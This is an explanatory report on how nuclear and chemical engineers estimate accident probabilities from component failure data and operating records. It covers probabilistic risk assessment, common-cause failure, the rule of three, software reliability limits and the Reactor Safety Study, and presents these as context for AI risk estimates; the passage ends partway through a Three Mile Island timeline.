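# Missing operational track record as a source of AI experts' uncertainty about catastrophe

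## How do nuclear and chemical engineers estimate the chance of a disaster?

Nuclear engineers can show the calculation behind a claim that a reactor is unlikely to melt down. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have no such calculation for a catastrophe, an outcome that kills a very large number of people or permanently takes control from humanity. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the difference arises because engineers can specify and bound a reactor's failure modes, the specific ways it can go wrong, while nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose system operating in open-ended settings.

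People often cite this gap to explain why AI experts' estimates of catastrophe are high, scattered, or both. Whether that explanation holds depends partly on how engineers calculate the chance of a disaster and how much of the calculation is based on measurement.

At a nuclear plant, a disaster means a large release of radioactive material, which usually follows core damage, overheating that seriously damages the reactor's fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, defines risk by three questions: which accidents could happen, how probable each one is, and how much harm it would do. In the NRC guide *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) credit this definition to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick.

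Engineers express the likelihood of an accident as a frequency, usually per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. If a plant loses power from the grid at a rate of 0.05 per year, the average gap between losses is 20 years, though two may happen in the same winter. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the average gap is 10,000 years, which is longer than any plant lasts. Such a number is useful mainly for combining with other numbers.

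Engineers have confidence in these estimates because they have failure rates for the parts, must design the plant to survive a fixed list of accidents, and use operating experience to revise both the failure rates and the design.

### Failure rates for parts

A standby pump can fail to start, stop after starting, or leak. Each is a separate failure mode with its own failure rate, per hour of running or per demand (an occasion when the plant needs the part to work). US plants report failures to a database at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and staff at Idaho National Laboratory check the reports and convert them into rates. The figures below come from *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021). They cover 2006 to 2020, except those for relays, which use older data.

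| Part and failure mode | Failures | Demands | Estimated chance per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generator fails to start | 136 | 61,363 | 1 in 450 |
| Turbine-driven standby pump fails to start | 105 | 22,512 | 1 in 190 |
| Motor-driven standby pump fails to start | 227 | 410,593 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Motor-operated valve fails to open or close | 346 | 593,626 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Relay fails to operate | 24 | 974,417 | 1 in 40,000 |

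Some of the estimates differ slightly from failures divided by demands because the statistical method allows for differences between plants. Each estimate also has a range. For the emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the grid fails, the 90 per cent range is about 0.15 to 0.3 per cent. There is much less data on the extra generators that a few plants keep for a total loss of alternating current. They failed 14 times in 625 demands, and their range is about 0.15 to nearly 9 per cent.

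Engineers assign a failure rate above zero even to a part that has never failed. Check valves, which let water flow only one way, never failed to open in 44,791 demands; the formula counts this as half a failure, which gives a rate of about 1 in 90,000. Some rates are extrapolated even for individual parts. Ma and colleagues list no failure count for large internal ruptures, the rarest valve failure, and for several types of valve the rate they give is a fiftieth of the measured rate for small internal leaks.

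Pooling the records of many plants requires assuming that members of a group are so alike, and work in such similar conditions, that the past performance of some helps predict the future performance of others. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Siu and colleagues consider it approximately true of components but false of whole plants. A plant's risk depends heavily on its own layout, site and procedures, and plants change over the years. This is the main technical reason engineers collect statistics on components such as valves and use them to calculate a plant's risk.

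### The design basis

Early reactor designers had few failure rates to work with, so they relied on design basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth, which Wellock (2021) calls the three D's in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

The design basis is the set of accidents that a plant must withstand. Engineers assume an accident, classically the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, calculate the resulting temperatures, pressures and flows, and size the equipment to cope. In US law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* defines design bases as the functions that each structure, system or component must perform and the values that serve as "reference bounds for design". The analysis is deterministic, meaning that engineers take the accident as given and make pessimistic assumptions about its course, without considering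 how likely it is.

Under the single-failure rule, designers must assume that something else breaks in addition to the accident itself. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant's own power supplies, including batteries, to do their safety job "assuming a single failure", which in practice means a second generator where one would have been enough. According to Wellock, the 1965 draft of the US design criteria applied the rule to the reactor protection system and the control rods. The 1967 draft extended it to electric power, cooling of the core and the containment building, and removal of the decay heat that fuel continues to produce after shutdown. The Code of Federal Regulations still lists single failures of passive components in fluid systems among the matters that need further work.

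Defence in depth means several layers of protection between the hazard and the public. In a typical power reactor these are the metal cladding around the fuel, the steel vessel and its piping, the containment building, and the emergency plans. Clifford Beck, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, wanted "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The single-failure rule does not address the need for defenses to differ. Two identical pumps protect against the random breakdown of one, but not against a design error in both.

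### Operating experience

Third, engineers treat small events as data about large ones. The NRC runs a congressionally mandated programme to find precursors, which are events that went partway to a serious accident. For each precursor, staff calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, given the failures that did occur. Siu and colleagues describe a similar use of such estimates after a new incident, when a higher estimate generally leads to a larger inspection team.

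Engineers use experience to improve their risk models as well as the hardware. After the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, analysts developed detailed methods for analysing fires and used them in their studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants. A French study found that a reactor in shutdown could, under some conditions, carry a risk of core damage comparable to one at full power, and the NRC commissioned analyses of two American plants in response. Early analysts had no record of how often the faults that begin accidents occur, so they relied on expert judgement. Later statistics showed that their estimates were too high.

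These rates change over time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* reports that performance has generally improved since the 1980s and early 1990s. For the 2020 update, analysts therefore dropped most data from before 2006, accepting a somewhat smaller sample so that the figures would describe how the plants run now. The agency repeats its analyses of grid-power losses and initiating faults every year and its component studies every other year, according to its *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary*.

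### Probabilistic risk assessment

A design basis shows that a plant survives the accidents on its list, but it doesn't estimate how likely other accidents are. This became a practical problem in 1966, when experts reviewing two large American reactors recognised that a molten core might melt through the vessel and also breach the containment building, so one failure could get through two layers of protection. According to Wellock, Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that, as a result, engineers could no longer argue that widespread damage was impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable.

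Nuclear and chemical engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to it. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed the general framework in 1967, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large PRA of nuclear power plants.

Analysts first list initiating events, such as a broken pipe, a loss of grid power, a fire or an earthquake. For each event, they draw an event tree that shows what could happen next. At each branch a safety system works or fails, and each path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core.

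To estimate the probability of each branch, the analysts then draw a fault tree, which works backward from a feared outcome, such as "no water reaches the core", to the failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. The tree has two main kinds of junction. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough, so analysts add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. At an AND gate, all the failures must happen together, so analysts multiply the probabilities if the failures are independent. The smallest combinations of failures that produce the outcome are called minimal cut sets. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the most direct pathways to system failure, and so a guide to where to focus further analysis or protection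 first.

Analysts enter the measured failure rates for pumps, valves and relays at the bottom of the fault trees, then use the fault trees to calculate the probabilities for the branches of the event trees. They multiply the values along each path and add up the results for the paths that end in core damage. The total is the plant's core damage frequency. A Level 1 study stops there, a Level 2 study also estimates the release of radioactive material from the plant, and a Level 3 study goes on to estimate the effects on people outside the plant.

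Since every input has a range, the output has one too. Analysts often have a computer draw values from all the input ranges thousands of times and look at the spread of the results. In an illustration by Siu and colleagues, core damage frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with 90 per cent confidence. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 in 100,000 because the few high values pull the average up. With the same median, a wider range gives a higher mean. Because the NRC compares the mean with its guidelines, greater uncertainty counts against a plant.

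### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A plant suffers an initiating fault, a loss of normal cooling, once in 10 years. A main safeguard then has to start, and it fails once in 1,000 demands. If it fails, a backup has to start, and the backup fails once in 100 demands. An accident follows only if both fail. The event tree has three paths:

| Main safeguard | Backup | Result | Frequency per year |
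|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | safe | 0.0999 |
| fails | works | safe | 0.000099 |
| fails | fails | accident | 0.000001 |

The last line is the product of the three figures: 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one accident in a million years.

A fault tree shows where the main safeguard's figure could come from. Suppose the safeguard needs a pump to start, a valve to open and a relay to close, and that these fail 6, 3 and 1 times in 10,000 demands. Any one of these failures disables the safeguard, so the analysts add the rates and get 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. Each minimal cut set combines a failure of the pump, the valve or the relay with a failure of the backup. Every set therefore contains two failures, so the plant meets the single-failure rule for this fault.

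The multiplication is valid only if a failure of the main safeguard does not make the backup more likely to fail. Suppose both are in the same basement, and a flood disables them together once in 10,000 demands. The chance that both fail is then about 0.00011, which is 0.0001 from the flood plus 0.00001 from independent failures. Multiplied by the fault rate of 0.1 per year, this gives 0.000011 accidents per year, or one in about 91,000 years. The flood makes an accident eleven times as likely, even though it occurs only a tenth as often as the main safeguard fails.

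The flood risk also changes which safety improvements are worth buying. If the safeguards failed independently, a backup ten times as reliable would cut the accident frequency tenfold. When the flood is included, the same backup lowers the frequency by only about 8 per cent, from 11 to 10.1 in a million per year, far less than moving the backup upstairs would.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. A fire, a manufacturing defect or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both machines has the same effect as the flood. Beginning in 1969, reactor vendors and regulators disputed the chance that the scram system, which shuts a reactor down in an emergency, would fail after an ordinary disturbance. General Electric put it at less than 1 in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff put it at 1 in 1,000, and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in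 10,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant whose warning had started the dispute, allowed for common causes in his estimate, and Wellock notes that one shared defect had already disabled the scram relays at a West German reactor. It is hard to get a number as small as General Electric's without multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts as if the failures were independent.

Analysts now treat common causes as a separate input with its own data. In a study of a cooling system at 31 boiling water reactors, Idaho National Laboratory used failure counts for individual parts up to 2020 and common-cause data from a separate 2010 update. Common-cause data are harder to collect than ordinary failure counts. In the invented plant, engineers could measure the main safeguard's failure rate with several thousand tests. They would need tens of thousands of demands on both machines together to see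 the flood often enough to measure its rate, and testing one machine at a time might never reveal it.

### The chemical industry's versions

Chemical engineers face the same problem, but their plants are less uniform. A reactor fleet contains many units of a few designs, while two chemical plants may have little in common except components such as pumps. Chemical engineers therefore rely more on studying each plant closely, and they use rounder numbers.

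Engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s to identify what can go wrong in a plant. A team of designers, operators and maintenance staff goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time. For each section, they combine quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "no flow" in a cooling line, the team asks what could stop the flow, what would happen next, and which safeguards are in place. The procedure is tedious because it is meant to make the team consider deviations that nobody would have thought of unprompted. It produces a list of scenarios, usually without probabilities.

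Analysts then use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to put rough figures on the worst of them. The method resembles following a single path through an event tree. They multiply the frequency of the initiating fault by the failure probability of each protective layer, usually rounding to powers of ten, and compare the result with the company's target. The invented plant above would have an estimated one accident in a million years. If the target were one in 10 million years, it would need another layer that fails no more than once in 10 demands. A layer counts only if it is independent of the initiating fault and of every other layer. Two alarms that read the same sensor count as one layer, and the backup would not count because of the flooded basement.

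Chemical companies draw their figures from shared failure databases. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, pools equipment records from its member companies, and oil and gas companies have run a joint database called OREDA since the early 1980s. The assumption that pooled equipment is exchangeable holds less well here than in a nuclear fleet, because a valve that handles corrosive slurry wears differently from one that handles clean water. This is partly why engineers round the figures to the nearest order of magnitude.

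In both industries, an accident that nobody thought of is missing from the trees or the HAZOP record, so it adds nothing to the estimated total, whatever its true frequency. Siu and colleagues accept that no practical analysis can guarantee a complete list of scenarios, and add that PRA generally deals with accidents too rare to check the models against accident statistics. Analysts can still check the inputs. When the NRC compared the component failure rates in earlier PRAs with later operating data, the two were generally consistent.

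Recent analyses of 61 US reactors estimate the chance of core damage at between about 4 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At the lower rate, a single reactor would run for 250,000 years, on average, before its core was damaged. Engineers calculated these numbers from failures of pumps, valves, relays and generators, which happen often enough to leave a record, rather than by counting past disasters.

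## How much can years without an accident prove?

Instead of adding up component failures, analysts can count the disasters themselves. Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, called this "global statistical analysis" in *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), to distinguish it from PRA. A count includes every accident whatever its cause, even one nobody had thought of, but it requires a lot of operating experience.

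### The rule of three

If accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of r per reactor-year, then the average number over T reactor-years is rT, and the chance of having none is e^(−rT). When a fleet has run for T reactor-years without an accident, high values of r are hard to believe, because they would probably have produced one by now. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would give such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is therefore the rate at which e^(−rT) = 0.05, which gives rT = 2.996, or a rate of very nearly 3/T.

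This is the rule of three. It works for separate trials as well as for years. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule gives only an upper limit, and a clean record is consistent with any rate below it, including zero.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, according to *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, a Los Alamos study. Just before the accident, that record could rule out only accident rates above 3/400, or about 1 in 130, per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 150 times lower.

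| Upper limit on the rate, per reactor-year | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time for a fleet of 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 130 | about 400 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 600 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300,000 years |

Anyone who believed the figure of 1 in 20,000 in 1978 was therefore relying on the fault trees. The record was consistent with that figure, but it would also have been consistent with 1 in 200. A group that reviewed the study for the NRC judged its method sound (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1978). In a footnote to the report, one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below "the limit set by experience".

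### Weinberg's argument

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg used the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a yearly radiation dose then considered acceptable raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly at 95 per cent confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

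Analysts were calculating the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. Weinberg was suspicious of such figures because nobody had proved that the list of failure modes was complete, and because the probability was too small to check. To measure it, he wrote, one would have to build something like 1,000 reactors and operate them for 10,000 years. Even that might not be enough, because at the calculated rate those 10 million reactor-years would produce one accident on average, with a 37 per cent chance of none. In 1957 the AEC had described the probability of a severe accident as exceedingly low on the basis of a poll of experts, but Wellock quotes its admission that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value.

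A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The reactor example includes both kinds. Four hundred reactor-years without an accident were enough to reject a rate of 1 in 50, and a fleet of 100 reactors could test a claim of 1 in 1,000 within a working lifetime. Observation is inadequate only for claims of much lower rates, the claims that designers of dangerous plants need to make.

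Weinberg's solution was partly to make the question matter less. Although regulators could not establish how very low doses of radiation affected people, engineers could build reactors that emitted at most a hundredth of the permitted amount.

### What one accident does

It is much easier to cast doubt on a claim of a very low accident rate than to support it. Suppose the rate is either 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and both are equally likely at first. Over 400 reactor-years, the average number of accidents is 0.02 at the lower rate and 0.4 at the higher one. The chance of at least one accident is therefore 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2 per cent, at the lower rate and 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent, at the higher one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weights each rate by how well it predicted what happened. After an accident,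 the probability of the higher rate rises from 50 per cent to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.02), or about 94 per cent.

| | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after 400 reactor-years with no accident | 59% | 41% |
| Probability after 400 reactor-years with at least one accident | 6% | 94% |

The clean record barely changes the probabilities. It would take nearly 3,000 accident-free reactor-years to raise the probability of the lower rate to 94 per cent. The result also depends on how probable each rate seemed beforehand. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of the lower rate would assign the higher rate a probability of only about 14 per cent after the accident, and could reasonably attribute the accident to bad luck.

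Engineers were arguing about starting points even before Three Mile Island. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, combined 310 reactor-years of American experience with the Reactor Safety Study and the views of its critics. They assumed that the study's most likely value was probably ten times too low, yet their combined estimate was close to that value. Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, explained that Apostolakis and Mosleh had expressed the 310 years as a probability distribution equivalent to observing minus 0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years. Expert opinion had entered the calculation as one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years, and the negative melts nearly cancelled it. In their *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that their distribution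 gave too much weight to very low rates.

Norman Rasmussen, who directed the Reactor Safety Study, cited the mistaken analysis to Congress in February 1979, a month before the accident, though he quoted its pessimistic end and warned that other analysts might have judged differently. Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method*, showed that the 310 years added little when handled conventionally. Under one reading of the Reactor Safety Study's range, including them lowered the median estimate of core-melt frequency only from 8.9 to 8.6 in 100,000.

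The two-rate calculation counts Three Mile Island as one accident of the relevant kind, but in 1980 people disagreed about how close it had come to a core melt. In *Generic Nuclear Safety Issues* (1980), Heising tried three illustrative values over 620 reactor-years. Counting the accident as 0.03 or 0.10 of a core melt left earlier estimates roughly unchanged, while 0.75, which she attributed to critics, produced an estimate about ten times that of the industry view. In *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (1984), Lewis, who had chaired the NRC's review group, still used the observation that no core melt had happened yet, which lowered his average estimate by a factor of two to four. Engineers later found that about half of the Three Mile Island core had melted.

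### Software and the billion-hour problem

The same arithmetic applies to software, but engineers have less other evidence to use. They can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a program fails because of design faults that are present from the start and take effect only with certain inputs. Some requirements are also extremely strict, such as the aviation rules that call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for critical aircraft systems.

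Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free testing could show about whether software meets very high reliability requirements. They calculated that, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. For a 95 per cent chance, the past record must be 19 times as long as the future period.

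Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if there is a great deal of it. In one of their examples, a program must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To conclude that the program meets the requirement, the observer must have believed before the test that it had almost a 50 per cent chance of surviving that long, so the test adds practically nothing.

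Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure. The wait would be 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, a single failure would give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

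Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In the test records of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, a nearly twelvefold increase in testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before it met their target. Finding the last of them alone would take about 340,000 years. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free record has to start again after each one.

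Systems that act rarely are an exception. A flight-control computer may handle ten inputs a second, but a reactor's emergency shutdown system may wait months for a real demand. Testers can simulate many such demands in a day. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They considered this optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process an input and someone has to check whether each answer was right.

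A developer's past successes don't provide enough evidence either. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini advised designing plants so that they don't need ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidance of the time followed this approach. It did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safeguard.

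Littlewood and Strigini revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible. Doubts were now about whether the simulated conditions were realistic and whether the test equipment detected wrong answers. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B, designed about twenty years earlier.

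They now put more weight on the probability that a program contains no relevant faults at all. Careful design and mathematical proof provide evidence for this, but little evidence about whether a faulty program would fail once in a thousand hours or once in a million. Later work on conservative Bayesian inference builds on this idea. An assessor states only the few beliefs the evidence can justify, then calculates using the most pessimistic probability distribution consistent with them.

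For example, suppose the assessor gives the program an even chance of being faultless and claims to know nothing about how bad it is otherwise. After T failure-free hours, its expected failure rate is at most 0.28/T. If the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the program is faultless, the limit is 0.04/T. Bringing the expected rate down to one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 280 million failure-free hours at even odds and about 39 million at 90 per cent confidence, compared with a billion for Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed observer. But 39 million hours is still about 4,500 years, and somebody has to justify the 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the obvious evidence, such as how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

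### Conditions for relying on a record

All of these calculations assume that the system and its use will stay the same, that the trials are independent, and that people notice the failures.

Even for reactors, what counts as the same system is debatable. Apostolakis and Mosleh pointed out in their 1980 reply that assuming a constant accident rate is a judgement, since plants differ and licensing rules change. Pooling more reactors tightens the statistical limit but makes this assumption less plausible. Lellouche's *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) added foreign commercial reactors and US Navy reactors to the American record, and concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's median could not be too low by more than a factor of four. His *Further Information on "WASH-1400"* (1981) raised the factor at the 95 per cent level to about nine. Both limits are much tighter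 than the one from 400 American reactor-years, but they depend on treating Navy reactors as evidence about power station reactors.

A system's track record may not predict its reliability in a new use, even if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

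The amount of evidence in an operating record depends on how independent its hours are. A thousand copies of a program that all receive the same inputs provide one test, however many hours they run. Reactors are a less extreme case, but 400 reactor-years accumulated over about two decades cover only two decades of weather, economic conditions and regulatory habits. A hazard that affects the whole fleet once a century could easily not have occurred in that time.

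Finally, a failure that nobody recognises is recorded as a success. Whether a failure is recognised can depend on how failure is defined as well as how closely people look. In their *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"* (1979), Apostolakis and Mosleh gave the example of emergency shutdown systems. From the same operating experience, the NRC counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, in one reading counted none in 114,332 tests.

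### "Proven in use"

Industrial safety standards turn these conditions into rules. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, normally requires manufacturers to follow strict development procedures, but it also lets engineers accept an existing component as "proven in use" based on its record. The component must have a restricted and clearly specified function, and the record must be for the specific configuration being used. Past operating conditions must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and any difference requires further analysis or testing. The documentation must also show that dangerous design faults are unlikely.

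For a system in continuous operation, the standard's most demanding level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Under the rule of three, supporting that rate at 95 per cent confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours, or 1,000 units running for 34 years. At the least demanding level, one failure in 100,000 hours, the same 1,000 units would need less than two weeks. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard recommends statistical testing for software but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

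Manufacturers often have good figures for units sold but poor ones for failures. Customers may replace a faulty valve without reporting it, or may not know that it is faulty until they need it. If only one failure in ten reaches the manufacturer, a record of T hours with no reported failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 30/T instead of 3/T. The 1,000 units would then need about 340 years without a reported failure to support a claim at the most demanding level.

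## How sure were engineers before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and what had they missed?

For most of the 1960s, American regulators thought of a serious reactor accident as a one-in-a-million event, a figure that came from judgement. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to calculate the probability for an internal review in 1965. One contractor used the little operating data there was and could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 trillion. According to Wellock, the AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the review. The industry was just as confident as the regulators, and one of its associations, the Atomic Industrial Forum, argued that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major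 meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

Such confidence can be misplaced for several reasons. The estimated probability of an accident may be wrong, the analysis may omit the accident entirely, or someone may know about the danger and fail to tell the people who run the plant. More operating experience helps to correct a wrong estimate, but it can't help with a known danger unless people pass the knowledge on.

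### How the Reactor Safety Study reached 1 in 20,000

The AEC commissioned its study partly to reassure the public. In 1957 its experts had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, and opponents of nuclear power had quoted the figure ever since. In May 1973, before his team had done much work on fault trees, Norman Rasmussen told the commissioners that the chance of a core melt with serious health effects was, as a rough estimate, one in a million. They told him to go ahead with the full study.

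The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) took three years and involved about 60 people. By then, American reactors of the types it covered had run commercially for only about 200 reactor-years, without a meltdown. The team examined two plants in detail, one with a pressurised water reactor and one with a boiling water reactor. They listed the ways each reactor could lose its cooling water, as well as the disturbances, called transients, that force a reactor to shut down and leave other systems to remove the remaining heat.

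The engineers' event trees and fault trees combined failure data for parts with estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. After screening thousands of paths, the engineers estimated about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000).

This result was alarming by the old standard of one in a million. It was 50 times higher, and it gave the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980 a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt every year. Wellock writes that the draft's figure of 1 in 17,000 "broke the spell" that one in a million had held over regulators. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures also turned out to contribute more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident that designers had worried about most.

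The executive summary sounded more comforting. In it, Rasmussen's team calculated that a typical core melt would probably kill nobody, and that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteorite. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, had wanted comparisons with everyday risks. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that Dixy Lee Ray, the agency's chairman, told Congress a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. The team admitted that it could not prove it had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

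### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. Lewis and colleagues approved of the method but found that the team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its results. They were sure a factor of five was too small but could not say what the right factor was.

Their most striking example concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to insert, and assumed a single rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables all the rods, it is 1 in a million. Unable to choose between these assumptions, the team multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave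 1 in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two values gives about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. There was no engineering reason to prefer one kind of average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They considered some other shortcuts less serious. For example, the team had fitted almost all its failure data to one type of statistical curve, and the reviewers judged that this would rarely distort a value by more than a factor of two or three.

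The reviewers could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, and the reviewers did not believe its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But the team had also used many of the regulators' pessimistic assumptions and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did during the Browns Ferry fire. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had no reason to believe the team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had understated the uncertainty.

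Lewis and colleagues also found that the NRC had not adjusted its research or regulation after Rasmussen's team identified transients, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. This finding, reported in September 1978, received less attention. Six months later, a transient, a small leak and human error together destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island.

The NRC had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" when it came out. In January 1979 Hendrie (1979), the agency's chairman, sent Congress a policy statement that withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary. The agency also said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA where the data were good enough, but staff took the statement as a warning. In the agency's short history *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth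 of PRA*, Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled the statement's "chilling effect".

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement. The times below come from the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which the mathematician John Kemeny chaired.

| Time | In the plant | In the control room |
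|---|---|---|
| 4:00:36 a.m. | The pumps that feed water to the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down | Alarms sound, more than 100 within minutes |
| 8 seconds later | A relief valve has opened to lower the rising pressure, and the control rods drop and stop the chain reaction | |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open, and cooling water escapes | A light goes off, and the operators assume that the valve has shut |
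| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute | |
| 4 to 5 minutes | | An operator stops one emergency pump and cuts the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5 to 6 minutes | Water in the reactor starts to boil | The operators begin to drain water from the system |
| 5:14 to 5:41 a.m. | The main coolant pumps shake because they are pumping steam as well as water | The operators turn off all four |
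| About 6:00 a.m. | The top of the core is uncovered, and hot fuel cladding reacts with steam to make hydrogen | |
| 6:22 a.m. | The leak stops | The operators close a backup valve |
| 6:48 a.m. | As much as two-thirds of the core is uncovered | |

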